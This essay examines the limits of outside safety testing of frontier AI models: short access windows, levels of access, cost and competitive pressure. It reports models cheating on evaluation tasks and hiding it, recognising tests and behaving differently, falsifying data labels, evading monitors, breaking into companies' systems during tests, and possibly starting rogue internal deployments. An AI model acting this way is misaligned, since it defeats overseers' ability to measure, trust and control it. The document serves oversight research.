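METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain an evaluation result can be. METR gives models software tasks, ranks the tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a length of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it left those attempts out. The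 71-hour estimate had a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the highest estimate was beyond the range that METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It relied mainly on scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other models.

Harder tests are expensive. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models, was asked for a tougher version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious undisclosed flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, forty flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone had run a test. A large developer could afford that more easily than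 a nonprofit. One frontier developer suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save money but would mean testing the model on other people's systems.

Other tests measure the wrong thing. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often a model creates vulnerabilities in software, or how much its responses vary with the prompt.

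### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests are hard to trust when a model recognises them, as GPT-6 Astra often did in Apollo's tests. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reported that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, had found that several Chinese models could also detect safety tests and adjust their behaviour. The lab gave one of them, Kimi K2.6, a score of 60% for "evaluation awareness". *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP, 2026), the press release for an international scientific review of AI safety, also listed this ability among the new difficulties for testing.

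A clean evaluation result can be harder to interpret than a bad one. METR learned that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse behaviour. A later model that showed much less misbehaviour might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that traditional testing before release cannot determine which, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

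### A small pool of testers

The people who can run these tests are a small, close-knit group. In September 2026, AI companies, other businesses and policy specialists were trying to decide which outsiders could be trusted to test models. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the leading companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. Companies and safety officials also argue that former employees of a developer are well placed to judge what a model can do.

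The shortage of organisations able to do independent reviews affects what developers are willing to promise. Anthropic's 2026 framework requires independent review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. The company argued that broader review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

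Keeping evaluators may be as difficult as finding them. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expected that an evaluator working in the same office for a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. Paying evaluators a similar salary would solve that problem, but Karpf thought they would lose their independence if the money came from Anthropic's own funders.

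### Whether release is the right moment to test

Better tests and more testers would still not be enough if the testing came too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before sale suits cars, toys and medicines because the main risk is to the people who use them. A powerful AI model, however, can harm the public as soon as it exists. Someone could steal it, or an employee could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue unintended goals while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Testing just before launch prevents little of this. METR still considered such testing probably necessary, but wanted developers to test earlier as well, at the latest before a model goes into wide internal use.

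In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, though no one had told them to attack the company. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test and that its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. The same month, Anthropic said its own models had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring used for its public products. The Hugging Face break-in hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but Amodei argued that more capable models with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

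Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. For instance, a tester who has only the finished model can't check whether the company's monitors cover every internal use. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had written in July that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm".

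Earlier testing has its own dangers. To learn what a model could do in the wrong hands, testers need a version that doesn't refuse, so trying hard to draw out its capabilities can make the test riskier. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that running models with "cyber safeguards off" and too little red-teaming was potentially a factor in recent incidents, though he didn't name a case. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, closer monitoring and stronger isolation would all help, but that it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

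By November 2026, it seemed that some models might never be released to the public. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. They said staff disagreed about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even whether to train new ones. If a developer ties its tests to public launch, a model that is never launched may never undergo them, even though the company's own staff use it every day. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

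Developers have begun to address this gap. Anthropic's regular risk reports include internal models, but only if the company itself decides they could add significantly to the risk from its public models. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let six people from Apollo work inside the company for four months to examine training and internal deployment.

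Testing before release can also come too early to find some faults. An AI agent's reliance on outdated information, for example, may appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers inserted malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. A developer can test before launch how well a model resists such prompts, but it can't foresee every trick attackers will invent.

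### What would remain if every developer slowed down

People who blame competition can reply that it makes many of these limits worse. *The Watchtower Imperative* argues in general terms that developers design tests to confirm that a model is ready for launch, when they should be looking for as many failures as possible, and that competitive pressure reduces the time for adversarial testing. Lawrence Chan traced several problems to developers admitting outside testers voluntarily, so that testers have to stay on good terms with them. Short testing windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all seemed to him "downstream of this problem". His explanation is convincing for time and access but less so for benchmarks, because a developer's goodwill doesn't change the price of an unpublished software flaw, although the developer could help to pay it.

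One way to separate the causes is to imagine that every developer took twice as long between models but still competed for customers. Slow studies would gain the most. Anthropic's laboratory trial was too slow only relative to the release of new models. If releases came half as often, its results might describe a model that was still the company's best. An expensive benchmark would stay useful for longer, so it would be better value. Testing organisations would have time to train new staff.

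A slower race between developers would hardly change other limits on safety evaluations, even though these limits come from competition or from the developers' power over access. Developers would still want high scores to advertise, so they would still be tempted to train on the benchmarks. They could still pay researchers more than a nonprofit can and turn away a tester who had embarrassed them.

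Models would also go on recognising tests. Both American and Chinese models can do this, which suggests that it comes with general ability and not from one company's haste, though all of these companies are competing. Competition may still contribute through the way developers train their models. Mills described reinforcement learning as one of the main sources of recent progress. In this method, a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. It also makes models better at gaming their rewards, so a developer in a hurry may accept more cheating in return for faster improvement. This may partly explain METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol. But METR didn't blame its unusable numbers on a lack of time, and a few more weeks with the same tasks probably wouldn't have fixed them.

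A slowdown would help with test recognition mainly by giving researchers more time. Amodei argued that an extra year or two would have helped little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone in a significant way, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong. This is a reasonable hope, but the extra time would help only if researchers made progress.

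Less competition would make internal deployment partly safer. Developers increasingly use AI to build the next generation of AI, so a company in a close race has a strong reason to put a new model to work before anyone has finished testing it. It would lose much less by testing first if its rivals were waiting too. A stolen model would still be dangerous, however slowly its developer worked.

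## Whether testing time has shrunk, and what is lost when it does

Time is the part of a safety evaluation that outsiders can measure most easily, because some system cards and testers' reports give the dates when access began and ended, while system cards rarely show how hard a tester tried. If competition is putting pressure on safety work, these access periods should have become shorter as more developers entered the market.

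### The Financial Times report

The belief that testing time has collapsed comes largely from one newspaper article. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, attributes the report to eight sources and adds that testing had become less thorough. GPT-4 was tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, but testers were getting days for o3, a reasoning model due out the following week. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the change "reckless" and thought it was a time for more caution.

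Complaints also concerned which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests require custom data and extra training of the model, and the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints that it then developed further. OpenAI replied that those checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

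OpenAI had faced a similar complaint a year earlier. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and that safety staff had felt pressured to complete new tests for catastrophic risks in a single week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The model came out on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes OpenAI's own dates for the outside red-teaming, which ran from early March until late June, six weeks after the launch. Both accounts can be true, since red-teamers could try successive versions over several months while staff could still have only a week for one particular set of tests.

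The same caution applies to the six-month figure for GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch in March 2023, but its system card doesn't state how long any of them had the model. The six months probably covers the whole period of preparation, in which people came and went and OpenAI built safeguards, whereas "just days" describes how long one group had. Some testers of o3 also had more than a few days. OpenAI said METR's work on o3 and the smaller o4-mini took 15 days, and METR wrote of "only three weeks". Testing time has probably fallen since GPT-4, but comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the drop.

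### The documented windows

The table below gives the testing windows that have a public figure. Most come from a list by miclchen, who researched it with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it, and advises readers to consult the originals. Each entry quotes or cites a system card or a tester's report. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is from OpenAI's system card, and the dates for GPT-6.2 Astra are from SecureBio's report. Days are calendar days unless marked otherwise.

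| Model | Released | Tester | Time | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months | Start of recruitment to launch; access not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Access to one checkpoint |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 10 weeks | Start of red-teaming to launch, on successive versions |
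| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days | First access to end of tests |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of tests |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 7 days | Most of the work |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 or 21 days | Work, according to OpenAI and METR respectively |
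| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 22 days | First checkpoint to preliminary results |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AISI, Apollo | Under 7 days | Time to evaluate; AISI had an early version |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 10 days | First checkpoint to preliminary findings |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | Testing |
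| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Work on two checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | Testing of a near-final version |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days | First access to final report, with updated versions on day 11 |

These figures are less comparable than they look. METR described its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as lasting two weeks, but its preliminary findings were ready ten days after it first received a checkpoint. It got access to GPT-5 four weeks before launch, but it isn't clear whether it still had access in the final week. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026, but these fell across Easter and included only six weekdays.

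A long testing window can also mean that testers worked on an early version of the model. Red-teamers had access to GPT-4o for ten weeks before launch because they started on versions that OpenAI was still training. Developers can always lengthen testing this way, but findings from an early checkpoint apply to the released model only to the extent that the two behave alike. METR received the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, which avoids this problem, but when METR listed what OpenAI had provided, it didn't state how long it had access.

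### Whether there is a trend

Testers do different work, so the fairest comparison is between one tester's evaluations over time. METR had 6 days to test o1-preview in September 2024 and 7 to test GPT-4.5 the following February. It later had two to three weeks with o3 and about three weeks with GPT-5, then less time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio's testing time more than doubled between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's fell from 8 days with Claude Opus 4.5 to 3 working days with Opus 4.6 ten weeks later. CAISI, the American government's testing body, had about a week with each of those two Claude models.

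The capability tests of late 2024 were much shorter than the red-teaming of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but part of the difference reflects a change in the kind of testing that developers reported. Since then, most testing windows have lasted between three days and three weeks, with no steady decline. GPT-5, released four months after the Financial Times article, had one of the longest.

In July 2026, some testers told Axios anonymously that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, and that usage limits kept them from making full use of the days they had. AISI wrote that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its work on GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, which tested Astra's hacking ability, was more positive. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* acknowledged OpenAI's commitment to testing and pointed to the depth of evaluation Irregular had been able to conduct. But unlike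 the testers who spoke to Axios, Irregular was writing publicly about a company whose next model it would presumably like to test.

The missing testing windows could be longer or shorter than the published ones. Testers have more reason to mention a deadline when it got in the way, which would make the published windows shorter than is typical. But a complete table would also include testers who got no access, at zero days. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access before release, although similar American organisations had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

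A shorter testing period is also easier to defend when a model closely resembles its predecessor, because testers already have tasks, working software and an earlier score for comparison. In 2023, testers had to create most of this for GPT-4.

Nobody knows how much a new model resembles the last one until someone has tested it. GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested both on competition mathematics without letting them write out any reasoning, and scored them on a scale like METR's, based on how long the problems would take a person. Sol scored 3.6 minutes and Astra scored 30.9. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high, because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, a more than eightfold increase in two months matters for safety, because a model that can reason without writing gives its monitors less to read. A tester who assumed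 Astra was a modest update would have looked for the wrong things.

### What a short window leaves undone

A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. This is a single anonymous recollection, and the article didn't describe the abilities, but the account is plausible. Testers begin with the dangers they expect. They find unexpected ones by using a model long enough to notice something odd and then building a test for it.

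Too little testing time tends to make a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is, because even planned tests take time to get working. When METR examined o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, it kept finding what it called spurious failures, in which a model fails a task for a fixable reason, such as misusing its tools, and would probably have succeeded otherwise. Small changes to the surrounding software raised the models' performance substantially. When METR's access ended, many of the remaining failures still looked fixable, and it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

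Tests of behaviour have a different problem, which is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic planned to launch the model on 5 February, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than those dates suggest. In preliminary tests Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model recognised that it was being tested so often that its good behaviour proved little. Apollo could have designed new experiments to get round this, but according to the passage of the system card that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected them to take "a significant amount of time" and decided not to give any formal assessment.

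Apollo's decision not to give an assessment was unusual and probably right. A statement in the system card that Apollo had found no serious problems would have reassured readers more than the evidence justified. Anthropic still released the model on schedule, with one fewer outside assessment. The short testing window was only part of the problem, since Apollo would have had its answer within days if the model had not recognised the tests. When a model recognises tests, evaluating it requires further research, which cannot be done in about a week.

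Apollo faced the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra, which it had three days to test, but this time it published results. One of them illustrates how running a test many times can make up for a short testing period when the test already exists. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about a 16% chance of seeing even one falsification. Bulk access presumably made the larger number of runs possible.

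AISI used single questions to measure how well Astra could control its written reasoning and how well it could do without it. AISI did not complete its tests on long tasks, although it had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to follow in the later steps of such tasks. As a result, it did not directly test whether Astra could evade a monitor. OpenAI did, and found that the model sometimes succeeded when told to try. The public has no outside check of OpenAI's measurements on this question.

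Tests are also getting longer. Astra's attack on a web browser took 41 hours in all. An outside tester with a three-day window would have had little more than a day left for everything else. As models become able to work longer without help, testing what they can do also takes longer, so a fixed window covers less of their ability each year.

### A worked illustration

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the length of a window might matter. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that takes a tester 20 working days to find on average, and that the tester is equally likely to find it on any day, given that it hasn't turned up before. The chance of finding it within t days is then

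1 − e^(−t/20),

where e is about 2.718. Three days give a 14% chance, eight days 33% and twenty days 63%. Even twenty days leave more than one chance in three of missing the flaw, and it would take 46 days to bring the chance of finding it up to 90%.

Assuming a constant rate overstates what testers get done in a short window, because they usually spend the first days getting the model to work with their tools. The second column of percentages below is based on five days of this set-up. The last column is based on no set-up and a tester who works twice as fast, perhaps because software does half the job.

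| Working days | Constant rate | Five days of set-up | No set-up, double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0% | 26% |
| 8 | 33% | 14% | 55% |
| 20 | 63% | 53% | 86% |

Doubling the speed has the same effect as doubling the time, so a tester would have to work nearly seven times as fast to match a twenty-day test in three days. Two independent teams working in parallel for ten days would do as well as one team working for twenty, provided they didn't repeat each other's tests.

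The same calculation also supports the argument that frequent releases make short windows less harmful. If a flaw persists from one model to the next, and a tester gets three days with each of six models, the chance of finding it by the end is 59%, almost as high as in a single twenty-day test. But the public uses the earlier models in the meantime. That may be tolerable if a model sometimes gives bad legal advice, but not if it helps someone make a pathogen, because finding the flaw in the fourth model is too late if somebody has already exploited it in the first. The calculation also doesn't apply to any flaw that first appears in the newest model.

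### Twenty business days

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard (2025) uses the same number, on the grounds that an evaluation has several stages and that completing them often takes this long when the system is substantially new.

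METR's trouble with o1 illustrates what those stages involve. A tester has to connect the model to its tools, fix failures unrelated to its ability, run the tests, read what the model did, and investigate anything that looks strange. Testers most often drop the last step, because it can't start until the others are finished. Both documents allow exceptions, and AEF-1 mentions only substantially new systems.

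By this standard, nearly every testing window in the table since the autumn of 2024 is too short. GPT-5 comes closest to meeting it. METR received the model exactly 20 business days before the launch, but its preliminary results were ready about a week before the launch. SecureBio had about 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra. More than six months after the EU published the Code, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the benchmark.

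These figures suggest that outside testers rarely have time for a full evaluation of their own, though they can usually run their existing tests and compare the scores with previous ones. The figures don't prove that the total time spent on testing was too short, because a developer's own staff may have the model for much longer than any outsider.

### How far competition is the cause

The eight sources for the Financial Times article blamed competition, as did Axios in July 2026, when it described American companies racing to get new models to market. This explanation is plausible because rivals' plans help determine the launch date, and outside testing comes near the end of the schedule, so delays in earlier work reduce the time left for it. GPT-4o seems to fit this pattern, since OpenAI's leaders had already chosen its launch date when staff were rushing through their tests. Anthropic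 described its arrangement with testers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

Launch dates alone are weaker evidence of competitive pressure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and claimed state-of-the-art performance, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. When both companies release a model every few weeks, some launches will fall close together by chance. And if OpenAI could hold Astra back for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, competition can hardly have prevented it from giving Apollo more than three days to test the model. One innocent explanation for the short test is that a near-final version didn't exist until the safeguards were nearly finished. Another possibility is that nobody at OpenAI thought a longer outside test was worth the trouble.

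GPT-5.6 raises a similar doubt. METR published its report on the model on 26 June 2026. Callahan reported in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that the US government cleared the model the same day and that it launched publicly on 9 July. METR might have continued testing for those 13 days without delaying the launch, if OpenAI had wanted it to and METR had had the staff.

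Competition also can't easily explain why the length of testing windows varies. The market was at least as crowded in the summer of 2025 as in the previous autumn, yet METR's windows had grown from one or two weeks to three. OpenAI gave Apollo three days in September 2026 and SecureBio eighteen days in October and November, while the same rivals were releasing models throughout. The tester, the kind of test and the state of the model all seem to matter. The most likely explanation is that competition leaves developers little slack in their schedules, but they decide separately how much of that time outside testers get, and they decide differently from one model to the next.

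Better disclosure would help settle whether testing time has shrunk. If developers published the planned and actual dates of each tester's access and of the launch, researchers could check whether testing windows shrink when a launch is delayed or when a rival launches first. At present there are about sixteen data points, and they measure different things.

### Automated and continuous testing

OpenAI's defence in 2025 was that software could do in days what used to take people months, and for some tests it was right. One measured portion of its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing time, counted in Nvidia A100 hours. That would take one chip almost 23 years, but about 2,800 chips could do it in three days. No group of human red-teamers could try as many variations in six months.

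Automation speeds up running a test much more than the thinking before and after it. Apollo could get 10,000 answers from Astra in a few days because it had already designed the task. With Claude Opus 4.6, it lacked an experiment that the model wouldn't recognize as a test, and more computing power would not have supplied one. Software also can't do much to shorten a laboratory study with human volunteers. Outsiders benefit less from automation than developers do, because they depend on how much access developers give them. Automation therefore probably makes up for lost days in jailbreak searches and large question sets, but does little to make up for them in the slow investigations that matter most when a model does something new.

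The other answer is to stop tying tests to launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw reasoning. METR was studying the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. Its assessment covered the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March, which matches the EU's 20 business days, and no company had to postpone a product for it.

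OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 it announced that outside groups would assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms for access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The agreements that followed in November give Apollo's staff four months inside the company, compared with the three days they had with Astra. The access is narrower than Sam Altman had promised (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*), but it gives testers time to design experiments, which Apollo had lacked.

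Continuous testing still can't replace a test of the finished product. Safeguards often change in the last weeks before a launch, and earlier tests can't find faults that those changes introduce. AISI found a flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards but couldn't properly check the repaired version. Evaluators who already know a model's predecessors and have their tools running would at least start such a check on the first day. In the worked illustration, removing five days of set-up raises the chance of finding the flaw in a three-day window from zero to 14%.

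## Why outside testers get limited access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to a model from information about it and from the time allowed for testing. A developer can provide a lot of one and little of another, and more of one does little to make up for a lack of another. Extra days are of little use to a tester who can see only what a paying customer sees. Even with complete records of the training data, a tester who can only put questions to a model will struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves, and a tester with three days has no time to read those records.

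### What each level of access reveals

A tester with no special access waits for the launch and uses the product like anyone else. The tester can see how the model treats ordinary users and whether a determined user can get past its safeguards, but not what the model could do without them. Usage limits may also prevent the tester from running enough trials for a reliable result. If the tester does find something dangerous, the public already has access to the model.

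Testers with early access usually work through an API, which lets software send prompts to the model and collect the answers. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access because testers can't look inside the model. The results depend on which version of the model the developer provides. The public version may refuse harmful requests, but a helpful-only version with the filters switched off lets testers measure how much harm the model could help someone do if they got past its defences.

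If the developer also shows the model's chain of thought, the tester can investigate why the model failed or misbehaved. A wrong answer may be an honest mistake, a disguised refusal or deliberate underperformance, and the written reasoning sometimes shows which. The reasoning can also mention that the prompt may be a test, but it is an incomplete record. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of unstated test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated recognition.

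Grey-box access lets the tester adjust the model and measure it more finely. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own data, helps show whether an ability the model doesn't display is missing or only suppressed. Log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text, help detect rare behaviour. If a model gives a certain dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester with a quota of 1,000 tries has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 46,000 tries to be 99% sure of seeing it. Log-probabilities could show the risk in a single query. This works only for brief answers that don't follow a long chain of reasoning, so it doesn't help with long tasks.

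White-box access covers a model's internal workings, including its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. These can help a tester judge whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. In an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI, the model o3's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers deleted its reasoning about possibly being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning while it worked, which an ordinary API doesn't allow.

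Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo had declined to assess this model because it recognised tests so often. Anthropic had a way round that problem that Apollo apparently lacked. Apollo wants outside testers to have access equivalent to whatever a developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the outside testers don't need it. Apollo would benefit from such a rule, but the o3 figures are a good argument for it.

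Outside testers cannot answer some questions about the company by testing the model, whichever version they get. Training data records indicate which dangerous subjects a model may have learned. The developer's own test results show whether its staff found something that the outside testers missed. Internal drafts can show what a published report leaves out. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of its report, so METR could see what the public version left out.

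Charnock and colleagues combined these kinds of access into three levels, each including everything in the one before. They matched the levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, although they acknowledged that the code is open to interpretation.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | API before release, helpful-only version, visible reasoning, filters off on request | Outline of training topics, the model's standing instructions, performance of its safeguards, brief statements about the developer's own results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
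| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
| AL3 | Activations and other internal workings, more flexible fine-tuning | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports, rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the test results |

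Charnock and colleagues thought developers could clearly provide AL2, since existing technical and legal safeguards could handle most of the security risk. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

### What testers receive in practice

Most documented tests give testers less time than even AL1 calls for. The usage limits that Axios reported in July 2026 add to the problem, because several testers often share a single connection and one team's large experiment can use up the allowance another team needed. Testers also get little information about training. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than the outline of training data that AL1 includes.

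METR's tests of two Anthropic models show how much the terms of access can vary within a few months. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 with API access and a small amount of additional information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it didn't have enough hard tasks. It concluded that Mythos 5 was probably in line with the existing trend, partly because Anthropic's additional information supported this conclusion.

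In September, Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with visible reasoning. It also supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a member of staff available for an interview. The access lasted half as long as AL1 specifies, but Anthropic shared considerably more information about its own results than AL1 requires. METR based its assessment mainly on that information and used its own tests as a supplement. This was a sensible use of ten days for a small organisation that has run out of hard tasks, but it meant that the outside assessment was largely an expert reading of the developer's figures.

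Developers also have a say in what testers publish. METR drafted the summary for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. In June, OpenAI kept a right of approval over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't compare the drafts with the published versions, so they can't tell whether either company removed anything important.

Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". A tester that loses a developer's goodwill could lose more than the chance to evaluate the developer's next model. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access to their models and free tokens to use them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR did the Mythos 5.1 work unpaid and raised commitments of about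 $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can financially afford to offend a developer, but donations can't replace a developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

### Deeper access in 2026

Outsiders gained deeper access to the companies during 2026. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October, it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted by one of its employees and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. Testers with only API access could not have found them, because they were in the companies' defences rather than the models.

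METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, drew on internal models and raw reasoning from the four companies it covered, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which facts METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

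METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

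The terms still protected the companies. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could have withdrawn without public notice. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public facts, and METR disclosed these changes only if it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting supporting details were lost as a result.

In September, Dario Amodei went further and committed to continuous access. He wanted embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can follow the decisions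 behind a model and speak directly to employees, but acknowledges that there were no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

METR followed in October. Six of its employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to what the company's own risk assessors have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

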